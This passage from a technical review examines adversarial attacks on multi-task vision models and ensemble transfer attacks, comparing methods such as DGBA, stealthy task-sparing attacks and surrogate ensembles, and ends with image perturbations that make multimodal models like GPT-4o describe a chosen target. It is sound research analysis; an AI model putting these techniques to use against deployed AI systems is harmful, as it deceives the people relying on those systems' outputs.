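The simplest attack runs PGD or Auto-PGD on one task's loss and ignores the rest. Mao and colleagues point out that this is more effective against the chosen task than a joint attack, because the perturbation doesn't have to be a compromise between tasks. It may do little damage to the other tasks.

Another option is to add up the losses and follow the gradient of the sum. This takes one backward pass, but one task's gradient can be so large that it determines the sign of the total gradient at almost every pixel, a problem called gradient dominance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on indoor scenes, summing the losses caused much the same pattern of damage as attacking segmentation alone.

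The attacker can also take the sign of each task's gradient and add the signs. Every task then contributes +1 or −1 at each pixel, whatever the size of its gradient. This prevents tasks with large gradients from dominating, but a pixel that hardly affects a task now counts as much as one that affects it strongly. With two tasks, the signs cancel wherever they disagree, and the pixel doesn't change. The method also needs a separate backward pass for each task.

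For example, suppose two tasks have losses of 10 and 0.5, and their gradients at a three-pixel image are (8, −2, 6) and (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2). The gradients sum to (7.9, −1.7, 6.2), which has the same signs as the first gradient, so summing the losses amounts to attacking the first task alone. The table shows the effect of a step of 0.1 if the gradients stay constant. Its last row divides each gradient by its task's loss before adding, which gives (0.8, −0.2, 0.6) + (−0.2, 0.6, 0.4) = (0.6, 0.4, 1.0).

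| Attack | Direction | First loss, from 10 | Second loss, from 0.5 | Sum of relative rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task alone | (+1, −1, +1) | 11.6 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Second task alone | (−1, +1, +1) | 9.6 | 0.56 | 8% |
| Sum of losses | (+1, −1, +1) | 11.6 | 0.48 | 12% |
| Sum of signs | (0, 0, +1) | 10.6 | 0.52 | 10% |
| Gradients divided by losses | (+1, +1, +1) | 11.2 | 0.54 | 20% |

The plain sum lowers the second loss, so the model does slightly better on the second task. The balanced step raises both losses by more than the sum of signs does.

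### Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack

The balanced step comes from Zhang and colleagues' Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack (DGBA), which measures every loss relative to its own starting value. For N tasks and a step of size η, the attack looks for the direction β that will

maximise (1/N) · Σ [Lᵢ(x + ηβ) − Lᵢ(x)] / Lᵢ(x)

where each entry of β is −1, 0 or +1. A rise from 10 to 11 then counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.55.

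Trying every possible β is out of the question, so the attack approximates the losses as linear. For a short step, Lᵢ(x + ηβ) − Lᵢ(x) is about η · β · ∇Lᵢ(x), and the objective becomes

(η/N) · β · Σ ∇Lᵢ(x)/Lᵢ(x)

The factor η/N has no effect on the best direction. What remains is a sum with one term per pixel, so the attacker can choose each entry of β separately: +1 where the combined gradient is positive, −1 where it is negative and 0 where it is zero. In short,

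β = sign(Σ ∇Lᵢ(x)/Lᵢ(x))

Zhang and colleagues describe the choice of a shared perturbation as an integer linear programme, which they solve by dropping the whole-number requirement and rounding the result. Their appendix shows that the answer is the sign of the combined gradient, so the attacker needs no solver. Each task's gradient is weighted by one over its loss, so a single backward pass is enough. PGD or Auto-PGD can use the combined gradient in place of the usual one.

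The gradient of log L is ∇L/L, and therefore

Σ ∇Lᵢ/Lᵢ = ∇(log L₁ + … + log L_N)

A DGBA step is thus an ordinary sign step on the sum of the logarithms of the losses. MTA, the shared generator of Guo and colleagues, also uses this sum. They proposed weights that adapt during training as future work.

DGBA recalculates its weights at each step from the current losses, so a task whose loss has tripled has a third of its original weight. The version built on Auto-PGD is slightly inconsistent. Its steps aim to increase the sum of the losses' logarithms, but it selects the best image so far by the sum of the losses' increases relative to their original values. If two losses both start at 1, it selects an image that brings them to 9 and 1 over one that brings them to 4 and 4, because the total increase is 8 instead of 6. The second image has the higher sum of logarithms and does more damage to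 the task whose loss the first image leaves at 1.

Dividing by the loss can also overcorrect. For depth estimation, Zhang and colleagues use the absolute error as the loss, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the error does. If the model's depth predictions are almost perfect, dividing by the tiny loss makes the depth gradient so large that it dominates the other tasks' gradients.

### Results on indoor scenes

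Attacks on several tasks need a common measure of damage, since depth error and segmentation accuracy have different units. Zhang and colleagues use average relative performance (ARP). They calculate the percentage by which the attack worsens each of a task's metrics, then average these percentages within each task and then across tasks, so a higher ARP means a stronger attack.

For example, an attack might lower mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions) from 40 to 10, raise the depth error from 0.5 to 2.0, and raise the error in surface normals from 20 to 30 degrees. These changes of 75%, 300% and 50% give an ARP of about 142.

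The main tests used the NYUv2 indoor scenes, the same three tasks as MTA, and 25 models ranging from independent networks to the all-shared model. The table gives ARP for PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column is the mean of the published figures for the individual models.

| Attack | Independent networks | All-shared model | Mean of 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation alone | 28.18 | 46.65 | 36.0 |
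| Surface normals alone | 18.23 | 53.36 | 38.1 |
| Depth alone | 62.14 | 105.74 | 87.9 |
| Sum of losses | 50.52 | 58.79 | 62.5 |
| Sum of signs | 67.85 | 83.56 | 85.5 |
| DGBA | 73.41 | 88.51 | 92.4 |

DGBA beat the sum of losses by about 30 points on average but the sum of signs by only 7, so most of the gain comes from stopping one task from dominating. DGBA's practical advantage over the sum of signs is that it needs one backward pass per step instead of three.

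Zhang and colleagues also added DGBA's weights to Auto-SAGA, which attacks several independent models. ARP rose from 71.07 to 88.53 on the independent networks and from 112.56 to 119.22 on the all-shared model.

The second dataset, Tiny-Taskonomy, adds keypoint and edge detection to the three tasks. DGBA had the highest score in 53 of 60 comparisons, but its lead was small. Across 15 models attacked with PGD, it averaged 247, compared with 243 for the sum of losses. At half the budget, DGBA averaged 164 and the sum of losses averaged 150. On the all-shared model, DGBA did worse than the sum of losses, scoring 196 against 231.

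The gap also narrowed when Zhang and colleagues trained models on attacked images to harden them. After training on DGBA images, the all-shared NYUv2 model had an ARP of 16.64 under DGBA and 15.98 under the sum of losses. Training on images from the sum of losses gave almost identical results, 16.62 and 16.03, so the balanced DGBA images had no clear advantage. Both kinds of training worsened the model's performance on unaltered images by about 16%.

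Zhang and colleagues estimate that the linear approximation ignores less than 0.38% of the change in loss at a budget of 8. This is far too low, because their bound has only one second-order term per altered pixel, while second-order effects can involve any pair of pixels. If the losses were that close to linear, a single large step would work as well as many small ones. But on the all-shared model, single-step DGBA had an ARP of 39.40, less than half the 88.51 of the PGD version. DGBA works because it calculates a new gradient at each step.

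### What average relative performance rewards

On the all-shared model, attacking depth alone beat DGBA by 17 points. This suggests a problem with the metric, because an attack that ignores two of the three tasks should not win a test of attacks on all three.

Mean IoU and pixel accuracy, the two segmentation measures, can fall by at most 100%, while depth error can rise without limit. Because ARP is a plain average, a large rise in depth error can make up for weak damage to the other tasks. In the earlier example, the attack with an ARP of 142 made the three tasks 75%, 300% and 50% worse. An attack that made them 90%, 150% and 100% worse would do more damage to two of the three tasks, but its ARP would be only 113.

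In Zhang and colleagues' Auto-PGD results, the damage was uneven across tasks. Attacking depth alone gave an ARP of 133.54 on the all-shared model, and the average damage to the other two tasks was 0.15 times the damage to depth. This implies that depth got about 308% worse and the other two tasks about 46% worse on average.

DGBA came first in 80 of 100 comparisons on NYUv2 (25 models, each with four underlying attacks). In the other 20, attacking depth alone had a higher ARP. Zhang and colleagues also searched for the best fixed weights for the three losses, in steps of 0.1 and with at least 0.1 for each task. With PGD, the best weight for depth was 0.8, the maximum allowed, on 20 of the 25 models. DGBA beat the best weights in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the 0.1 minimum excluded attacking depth alone from the search. On the all-shared model with PGD, the best weights reached an ARP of 75.88,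 compared with 105.74 for depth alone.

The dominant task is different on Tiny-Taskonomy, where each task is measured by its own loss. The segmentation loss has no upper limit, and attacking segmentation alone gave an ARP of 231.23 on the all-shared model, slightly more than attacking the sum of all five losses. A high ARP is therefore weak evidence that an attack harms every task. A tester who needs to know whether it does should look at the damage to each task, especially where the damage is smallest.

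### Weights that follow the weakest task

The min-max attack on several models gives most weight to the model hardest to fool. In *Robust Multi-task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-max Optimization* (2025), Guo, Li and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks. Their attack updates the task weights as it runs, so that it concentrates on the tasks it has damaged least. They report that it damages the most resistant task much more than existing methods do.

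Comparing tasks is harder than comparing models. Several classifiers can share a loss function, but a depth loss of 2 and a segmentation loss of 0.2 don't show which task is closer to failing. A min-max rule therefore needs a common scale, such as the relative rise in each loss. In the three-pixel example, the smaller of the two relative rises is 8% for DGBA, 4% for the sum of signs and −4% for the sum of losses. Weights based on these rises would need no extra backward passes, because the rises depend only on the losses.

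A badly chosen rule can make dominance worse. *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) proposes an attack called WGD, which gives more weight to tasks with a high ratio of current loss to initial loss. The rule is adapted from GradNorm, a training method, where losses fall and a high ratio indicates a task that is learning slowly. An attack raises losses, so WGD gives more weight to tasks it has already damaged.

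If one task's loss has risen from 1 to 4 and another's from 1 to 1.2, WGD gives the first task more than three times the weight of the second, while DGBA does the reverse. Zhang and colleagues found that DGBA was stronger than WGD at every budget they tried and spread the damage more evenly.

### Attacks that spare chosen tasks

An attacker may want to damage one task while leaving the others intact, so that the system seems to be working normally. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a constrained problem:

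maximise Lₐ(x + δ), subject to Lᵢ(x + δ) ≤ Lᵢ(x) for every other task i

where a is the attacked task and δ stays within the budget. The constraints are hard to enforce directly because all the tasks depend on the same features. The attack therefore maximises a weighted sum in which the attacked task has a positive weight and the spared tasks have negative ones.

If a negative weight is too small, the spared task suffers. If it is too large, the attack weakens. After each step, the method therefore adjusts the weight of every spared task:

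wᵢ ← wᵢ − λᵢ · (Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x))

Suppose a spared task has a weight of −0.5, λᵢ is 5, and the loss has risen from 0.40 to 0.46. The new weight is −0.5 − 5 × 0.06 = −0.8, so the next step protects the task more strongly. If the loss then falls to 0.38, the weight rises to −0.7. Whenever the loss is at or below its original value, the method also reduces λᵢ, which keeps the weight from swinging back and forth. Each step still takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a few operations per task.

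The next table shows results on an undefended NYUv2 model with a budget of 8/255. "Ordinary" means PGD on the attacked task alone. Lower mean IoU and higher errors mean more damage.

| Attacked task | Attack | Segmentation, mean IoU | Depth error | Surface normals, error in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Segmentation | Ordinary | 10.11 | 78.36 | 36.23 |
| Segmentation | Sparing | 12.32 | 39.56 | 23.21 |
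| Depth | Ordinary | 14.58 | 240.52 | 41.16 |
| Depth | Sparing | 52.83 | 225.11 | 22.36 |
| Surface normals | Ordinary | 18.91 | 93.36 | 68.05 |
| Surface normals | Sparing | 46.93 | 38.03 | 63.29 |

The sparing attacks were almost as strong as the ordinary ones on the attacked task, and every spared task did at least as well as without an attack. Segmentation improved by six points when the attack targeted depth. The attack pushes the outputs of the spared tasks towards their correct labels, so an attacker without those labels would need a substitute, such as the model's own predictions on the unaltered image.

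On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the sparing attack sometimes did more damage than the ordinary one. At the same budget, it raised the error in disparity, a quantity related to depth, from 81.51 to 1,008, while the ordinary attack raised it to 825. Adding constraints can't make the best possible attack stronger, so the ordinary attack must have been well short of the strongest one possible.

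Guo, Zhang and colleagues report similar results for adversarially trained models, but in their tables these models have exactly the same scores on unaltered images as the undefended ones. Adversarial training normally changes these scores, so the comparison with the unattacked model is doubtful.

Leaving one task unharmed may hide an attack from someone who monitors overall performance, but it can create contradictions between the tasks' outputs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that checks for such contradictions. In its tests, attacking one of two tasks left the other mostly unaffected, and the low agreement between them made the attack detectable. Attacking both tasks jointly damaged both, though their outputs could still disagree about the position, size and labels of objects. An attacker who knows about the defence can add a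 term to the attack's objective that rewards agreement, but weighting it heavily may weaken the attack.

### Do more tasks make a model more robust?

If tasks are hard to attack together, training a model on more of them might be a defence. Mao and colleagues support this idea with a theorem and two sets of experiments. They define vulnerability as the largest change in the loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over the data. For a small budget, this is roughly proportional to the length of the loss gradient.

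The theorem considers M tasks with equal weights, and assumes that their gradients average zero over the data and all follow the same distribution. If ρ is the average correlation between two tasks' gradients, the vulnerability of the averaged loss is proportional to

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

If the gradients of the M tasks are uncorrelated, attacking all the tasks together raises their average loss 1/√M times as much as attacking one task raises that task's loss. For four tasks, that is half as much. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 79% for four tasks and stays above 71% however many tasks are added. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, adding more doesn't weaken the attack.

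Mao and colleagues first tested joint attacks. The joint gradient generally became shorter as they added tasks, except with depth estimation, an exception they attribute to its wide range of output values. On Cityscapes, adding depth estimation and image reconstruction to segmentation raised mean IoU under attack only from 15.75 to 16.36. Depth error under attack fell from 6.81 for a depth-only model to 5.81 for the three-task model.

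The second set of experiments tested whether an extra task protects the main one when the attacker ignores the extra task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Mao and colleagues trained 110 models on pairs of tasks from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, and attacked the main task with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 4. In 90 of the pairs, the main task did better under attack than in a single-task model, and the average improvement was about 10%. Segmentation improved by 45% when the second task was depth, but by only 3% when it was 3D keypoints.

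Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 935 models trained on combinations of the same 11 tasks. They confirmed that extra tasks protected the models when the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, as in the theorem, but found no reliable protection when it limited the largest change to any pixel. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mao and colleagues also limited the change per pixel.

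Other differences probably matter more. Ghamizi and colleagues found no reliable benefit at budgets above 4/255, and Mao and colleagues ran their 110-pair test at exactly that budget. In training, Mao and colleagues gave the main task a weight of 1 and the extra task a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, while Ghamizi and colleagues started with equal weights.

The third difference is the strength of the attack. Ghamizi and colleagues published results for 20 pairs of tasks drawn from a set of five, using models trained with either equal weights or weights tuned for accuracy on unaltered images. The table shows the number of pairs in which the main task was less vulnerable than in the equal-weight study's single-task model.

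| Attack on the main task | Equal weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 25 steps | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Auto-PGD | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Tuned weights seem to protect every pair against PGD, but the protection disappears under Auto-PGD. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that the weights made the gradients less useful to PGD without making the model harder to fool. For the single-task depth model, the relative rise in error was 5.61 under PGD and 23.88 under Auto-PGD, so 25 steps of PGD were too weak even without a second task. Mao and colleagues used more steps when they tested 110 pairs, but they did not use Auto-PGD, so some of their gains may have the same cause.

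The results also depend strongly on the task. Under Auto-PGD with equal weights, all four extra tasks made surface normals less vulnerable, but none made edge detection less vulnerable. Larger models did worse. When the attacker chose one task, 80% of the multi-task models with ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 backbones were more vulnerable than their single-task versions.

Ghamizi and colleagues offer a second theorem, which drops the assumption that all the gradients have the same distribution. With equal weights, the rise in vulnerability from adding a task is at most

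ε · (average gradient length of the new task + largest average gradient length among the existing tasks)

The formula doesn't include the number of tasks. It gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that adding a task will do harm, though it can. Suppose two tasks have perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 10. Their average has a length of about 5, so the joint loss is about five times as vulnerable as the first task's loss alone and half as vulnerable as the second's. Mao and colleagues' exception for depth fits this explanation. In Ghamizi and colleagues' own tests of joint attacks, segmentation accounted for most of the rise.

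Ghamizi and colleagues left out Cityscapes because, according to the preprint of *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, its images vary less and models trained on it are weak even against single-task attacks. Their rebuttal therefore leaves half of Mao and colleagues' evidence untested. But their Taskonomy results are strong enough to rule out a general rule that more tasks make a model more robust.

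A developer would have to test particular combinations, which takes a lot of computation. Ghamizi and colleagues found that the vulnerability of small ResNet-18 models was a good predictor of the vulnerability of ResNet-50 models with the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.94. The vulnerability of models trained for only a third of the usual time was a much poorer predictor, with a correlation of 0.55.

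### How damage spreads through shared layers

Zhang and colleagues attacked one task with Auto-PGD and divided the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the attacked one. A ratio near zero means the damage is mostly confined to the attacked task. The table gives this ratio for six NYUv2 models that share between zero and five blocks of layers.

| Blocks shared | Attack on segmentation | Attack on surface normals | Attack on depth |
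|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

For segmentation, the ratio rises with every additional block, from 0.02 to 0.46. For surface normals, it also rises, apart from one small drop. For depth, it changes only slightly. A plausible reason for the rise is that a perturbation that distorts shared features affects every head that uses them, whereas independent networks have no features in common. With only one model at each level, small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance, but the overall rise for segmentation and surface normals is large.

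Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing makes models more vulnerable, citing a rise in ARP under DGBA with Auto-PGD from 87.58 for independent networks to 108.57 for the all-shared model. The models in between don't follow a steady trend. In order of decreasing parameter count, the eight models in their main comparison score 87.58, 94.44, 121.30, 122.50, 100.94, 115.62, 115.79 and 108.57. Of all 25 models, 14 have a higher ARP than the all-shared one, including some that share very little.

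On NYUv2, every model with some sharing was more vulnerable than the independent networks. The order was reversed on Tiny-Taskonomy, where, under the same attack, the independent networks had the highest ARP of all 15 models (270.25) and the all-shared model had the lowest (192.85). The reversal may partly reflect the metric, because segmentation has a large influence on ARP there. Sharing layers can let damage spread more easily between tasks without making the whole model more vulnerable, because it also changes how strongly an attack can affect each task in the first place.

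## Reaching models the attacker cannot inspect

When the victim is a black box, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on surrogate models and rely on it transferring to the victim. More surrogates usually make transfer more likely, but each one adds a gradient evaluation to every step of the attack.

### Why perturbations transfer

A small perturbation δ changes the victim's loss by about δ · g, where g is the victim's gradient. The perturbation therefore raises the loss when δ · g is positive, even if δ doesn't follow g closely.

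For the three-pixel image used earlier, the first model's gradient is (0.03, −0.002, 0.05) and the second's is (−0.01, 0.04, 0.02). FGSM on the first model moves the pixels by +8, −8 and +5. This lowers the second model's loss by 0.30 (−0.08 − 0.32 + 0.10 = −0.30), so the perturbation doesn't transfer. If the attacker uses both models, the gradients add up to (0.02, 0.038, 0.07) and the pixels move by +8, +8 and +5. The two losses then rise by about 0.47 and 0.34.

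A photograph has so many pixels that a transferred attack can succeed even when the surrogate's gradient agrees only weakly with the victim's. Suppose all the entries of the victim's gradient have the same size, and the surrogate's gradient has the same sign at 55% of them. The victim's loss then rises by 55% − 45% = 10% as much as in a white-box attack with the same budget. If the white-box attack would succeed with a tenth of that budget, the transferred perturbation may succeed too.

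The usual explanation for this agreement is that models trained on similar photographs learn many of the same features. But a strong attack on one model also exploits details that the other models don't share. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, FGSM perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled that model on 49.2% of images and fooled 12 other models and defences on an average of 28.7%. Ten steps of I-FGSM raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered the average on the other 12 to 21.7%. Adding momentum raised that average to 33.1%.

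Transfer also depends on the shape of the surrogate's loss around the perturbation. A perturbation on a narrow peak may not affect a victim whose peak is in a slightly different place, but the same shift makes little difference on a broad plateau. MEF, the best gradient attack in the review, searches for such flat regions. Its perturbations, computed on ResNet-50 alone, fooled four transformers on about 82% of images, compared with 23% for MI-FGSM.

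### Surrogates as training data

Attacking several surrogates also makes the attack less likely to rely on the details of any one model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a problem of generalisation. The attacker adjusts an image on a sample of models and hopes that it fools a new one, much as a developer adjusts a model's weights on a sample of images and hopes that the model works on new ones.

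For a targeted attack, the attacker would like to minimise the average loss over all possible models, where the loss is low when a model outputs the target. In practice, the attacker can only minimise the average over T surrogates:

minimise (1/T) · Σ L(fᵢ(x + δ), target) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Liu and colleagues prove that if the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the victim, the image found with T surrogates approaches the ideal image, the one with the lowest average loss over the whole population, at a rate of 1/√T. The gap between the two images' average losses shrinks at a rate of 1/T, so doubling the number of surrogates halves it.

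The theorem applies as the number of surrogates, T, grows without limit, and it is a poor guide to realistic numbers. For cross-entropy, the gap is about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000, so with 64 surrogates the formula gives a gap of nearly 1,200, while the losses in the experiments range from 0 to about 10. The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image, but with a tight budget that image usually lies at the edge of the allowed range, where the gradient need not be zero.

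Independence is another problem, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their surrogates and victims are public models trained on ImageNet, and many of the surrogates are close relatives. The 64 include eight RegNets, seven VGGs, six EfficientNets and five ResNets. If every pair of models has a correlation of ρ, averaging over T of them reduces random variation only as much as averaging over

T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

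independent models. With a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), 64 surrogates are worth 4.7 independent ones, and no number of surrogates is worth more than 5.

### Gradient conflict in large ensembles

A large set of surrogates also makes each step of the attack less effective on any one of them. If the gradients of T surrogates are perpendicular and equal in length, as with uncorrelated tasks, their average is 1/√T as long as each one and has a cosine similarity of 1/√T with each. That similarity is 0.5 for four surrogates and 0.125 for 64. Taking the sign of the average restores the size of the step but not its alignment with the individual gradients. The alignment is even weaker if some gradients point in opposing directions.

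Liu and colleagues measured the length of the average gradient after ten steps, using 1 to 30 surrogates. With MI-FGSM, the length fell towards zero as they added surrogates. They suspect that ordinary classifiers' gradients point in nearly random directions and so cancel when averaged. A short average gradient doesn't prove that an attack has stalled, because it also occurs when an attack has reached its best compromise. MI-FGSM's success rate on unseen models still rose with more surrogates, but it stayed below that of attacks designed to reduce conflict between gradients.

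**Variance reduction.** One remedy is SVRE, short for stochastic variance reduced ensemble. It first computes the average gradient over all the surrogates at the current image. It then takes several small inner steps, each using one randomly chosen surrogate i, with the direction

new gradient of i − old gradient of i + old average gradient

The subtraction removes most of what is peculiar to surrogate i and keeps the change in its gradient since the inner steps began. For example, if a pixel's average gradient is 0.1 and surrogate i's gradient has gone from 0.6 to 0.5, the corrected value is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0, whereas surrogate i alone would give 0.5. If the attacker stores the old gradients, each inner step takes one extra gradient evaluation.

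**Common weaknesses.** The common weakness attack (CWA) looks for an image close to a good solution for every surrogate. Let pᵢ be the best image for model i in the neighbourhood of x, and Hᵢ the curvature of the loss there. The model's loss at x is then about

L(fᵢ(pᵢ), y) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

The second term is small if the loss is flat around pᵢ or x is close to pᵢ. With one pixel, a curvature of 2 and a distance of 3, the term is 9. Halving the curvature reduces it to 4.5, and halving the distance instead reduces it to 2.25.

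To bring the surrogates' solutions closer together, CWA makes a small move for each surrogate in turn and computes each gradient where the previous move ended. It then uses the total movement as the direction for the full step. With two surrogates and moves of size β that raise the loss, the second gradient is about g₂ + βH₂g₁ instead of g₂. Averaged over both orders, the extra term is β/2 times the gradient of g₁ · g₂. The attack therefore also moves towards images where the two gradients agree.

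AdaEA and SMER both adapt the weight given to each surrogate. AdaEA also filters out the parts of the gradients on which the surrogates disagree, while SMER makes separate updates for individual surrogates and adjusts their weights by reinforcement learning. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* that AdaEA gains stability by discarding some of the variety among the surrogates, whereas SMER keeps the variety but has a less accurate update direction.

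The problem is worst when the surrogates include both convolutional networks and transformers, because these rely on different parts of an image. Zou and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and covered the regions most important to ResNet-18 with random noise. This lowered the accuracy of other convolutional networks by up to 30%, but that of transformers by less than 10%. Their attack, NAMEA, therefore computes two sets of gradients, one from the full image and one with each surrogate's most important regions covered by noise. It adds the second set only in regions that had mattered little to the surrogate. This takes at least twice as many gradient evaluations as using the full image alone, plus the computation to find the important regions.

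### How much the remedies help

The 2026 review compared several ensemble attacks under the same conditions. It used four convolutional surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). The attacks were non-targeted, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps by default. The table gives averages of the published success rates for the surrogates and for two groups of unseen victims.

| Attack | Four surrogates | Four transformers | Five defences |
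|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| SVRE | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| CWA | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| AdaEA | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| SMER | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| MBA | 98.9% | 71.0% | 56.6% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, only MBA clearly improves on plain averaging. It fine-tunes a surrogate to obtain a range of plausible weights and attacks several models sampled from that range. AdaEA and SMER are within two points of plain averaging in both groups of victims, SVRE is slightly worse in both, and CWA is much worse on transformers. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that attacks with adaptive weights or adjusted gradients outperform plain averaging.

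Using four surrogates instead of one helped much more than most of these refinements. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the transformers on 22.8% of images and the defences on 31.5%. Plain averaging over four surrogates raised these rates to 54.4% and 50.4%, but required four times as many gradient evaluations.

The gain was uneven across transformers. Plain averaging fooled the original vision transformer, ViT, on 32.2% of images, PiT on 52.6%, Swin on 65.3% and Visformer on 67.5%. Targeted attacks were even less successful on transformers. A plain ensemble reached the target on almost 99% of images or more against three of the convolutional networks, but on less than 1% against every transformer. MBA averaged 41% on the transformers.

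These results don't rule out a benefit from CWA or SVRE in larger ensembles. Four convolutional networks may have too little gradient conflict for either method to help, and ten steps may be too few for CWA. With 40 steps and many more surrogates, Liu and colleagues found a clear advantage for both methods.

### Unequal tests

The baseline can make a method look much better than it is. Zou and colleagues combined the ensemble methods with two underlying attacks, I-FGSM and a version of it with momentum (MI-FGSM). The next table shows the average success rate on nine transformer victim models.

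| Ensemble method | Without momentum | With momentum | Lead over plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 20.3% | 39.3% | |
| SVRE | 18.9% | 37.1% | −1.4, then −2.2 points |
| AdaEA | 30.8% | 44.3% | 10.5, then 5.0 points |
| CWA | 30.5% | 40.3% | 10.2, then 1.0 points |
| SMER | 32.6% | 48.4% | 12.3, then 9.1 points |

Without momentum, CWA looks about 50% better than plain averaging. Adding momentum removes nearly all of CWA's lead and requires no extra gradient evaluations. NAMEA reached 46.7% without momentum, well ahead of the other methods without momentum but only seven percentage points above plain averaging with momentum.

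Unequal computation can have an even larger effect. Many recent attacks average gradients over several altered copies of the image, so comparing attacks at ten steps each does not account for the extra computation. One such attack, OPS, fooled the four transformers in the 2026 review on 94.8% of images using ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. An attacker can therefore use extra transformations instead of extra models, but a fair comparison of the two approaches would give each the same number of gradient evaluations. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report this computation.

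Averages that include the surrogates also overstate transfer. The review reports an overall success rate of 66.8% for plain averaging, but only 52.2% on the nine unseen victims. Its success rates also include errors the models would make without an attack. This probably explains why the adversarially trained model has an error rate of about 40% even under very weak attacks.

Two other details affect comparisons. Newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones, so an attack is easier if it is tested on old weights. Some papers also leave the pixel values of altered images unrounded, but image files can store only whole values. Wang and colleagues advise saving each image in a standard format before testing it.

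### What 64 surrogates buy

Most ensemble attacks use only a few surrogates. Liu and colleagues tested sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 classifiers, chosen at random from a pool that included convolutional networks and transformers. They attacked 100 images with a budget of 8/255 and five targets (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), then tested the attacked images on seven unseen classifiers.

The attack combined CWA with a method that randomly changes the frequencies in several copies of the image and computes gradients on those copies. With "car" as the target, it succeeded on 58% to 79% of images against three victim models. A version with momentum but no frequency changes succeeded on 44% to 69%.

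Over the tested range, success rates roughly followed

success rate = α · log T + C

where α and C are constants that Liu and colleagues fitted to the results. They report that α depends on the victim's architecture for a given target, while C also varies with the attack's settings. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points, α · log 2, while the number of gradient evaluations doubles.

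Suppose one surrogate gives a success rate of 10% and each doubling of the number of surrogates adds 10 percentage points. The table shows what each success rate would require with 40 steps and one copy of the image per surrogate.

| Surrogates | Success rate in this example | Gradient evaluations per image | Extra evaluations per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40 | |
| 2 | 20% | 80 | 4 |
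| 4 | 30% | 160 | 8 |
| 8 | 40% | 320 | 16 |
| 16 | 50% | 640 | 32 |
| 32 | 60% | 1,280 | 64 |
| 64 | 70% | 2,560 | 128 |

The last doubling takes 32 times as much computation per added point as the first. Using random copies multiplies every figure in the last two columns by the number of copies. Liu and colleagues' formula implies that the number of surrogates has to grow exponentially to keep the success rate rising steadily, which is the reverse of their description of the success rate as converging exponentially.

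The line can't continue indefinitely either, since in this example it would reach 100% at 512 surrogates. For non-targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues reduced the budget to 2/255 because success otherwise reached 100% too quickly to show a trend. The fitted lines were typically off by about five or six percentage points, similar to the sampling error from 100 images. The results are good evidence that more surrogates help, but they can't distinguish a logarithm from other curves that flatten slowly.

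The pattern also held for six defended models, even though all 64 surrogates were undefended. Adding surrogates raised the attack success rate by over 20 points on adversarially trained models, over 30 on DiffPure (which cleans images with a generative model), and over 70 on an older denoising defence.

### Transfer to multimodal models

Liu and colleagues then attacked models that describe images in words, using 12 CLIP models as surrogates. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to turn a picture and its matching caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The attack moved each image's embedding towards that of a picture of the target.

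The paper's abstract claims success on more than 90% of images with GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time. The success rate exceeds 90% for three of the five targets, at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Target | GPT-4o, budget 8/255 | GPT-4o, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% |
| Car | 22% | 52% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% |

The attack counted as successful if GPT-4o's description mentioned the target at all. A stricter test also rejected images that the model described as noisy or altered. At 8/255, success rates under this test were about ten points lower.

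These success rates come from commercial models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, that newer models have since replaced. The newer models may use different image encoders or process images differently before encoding them, so finding the success rate on a current model requires a new test.

### X-Transfer

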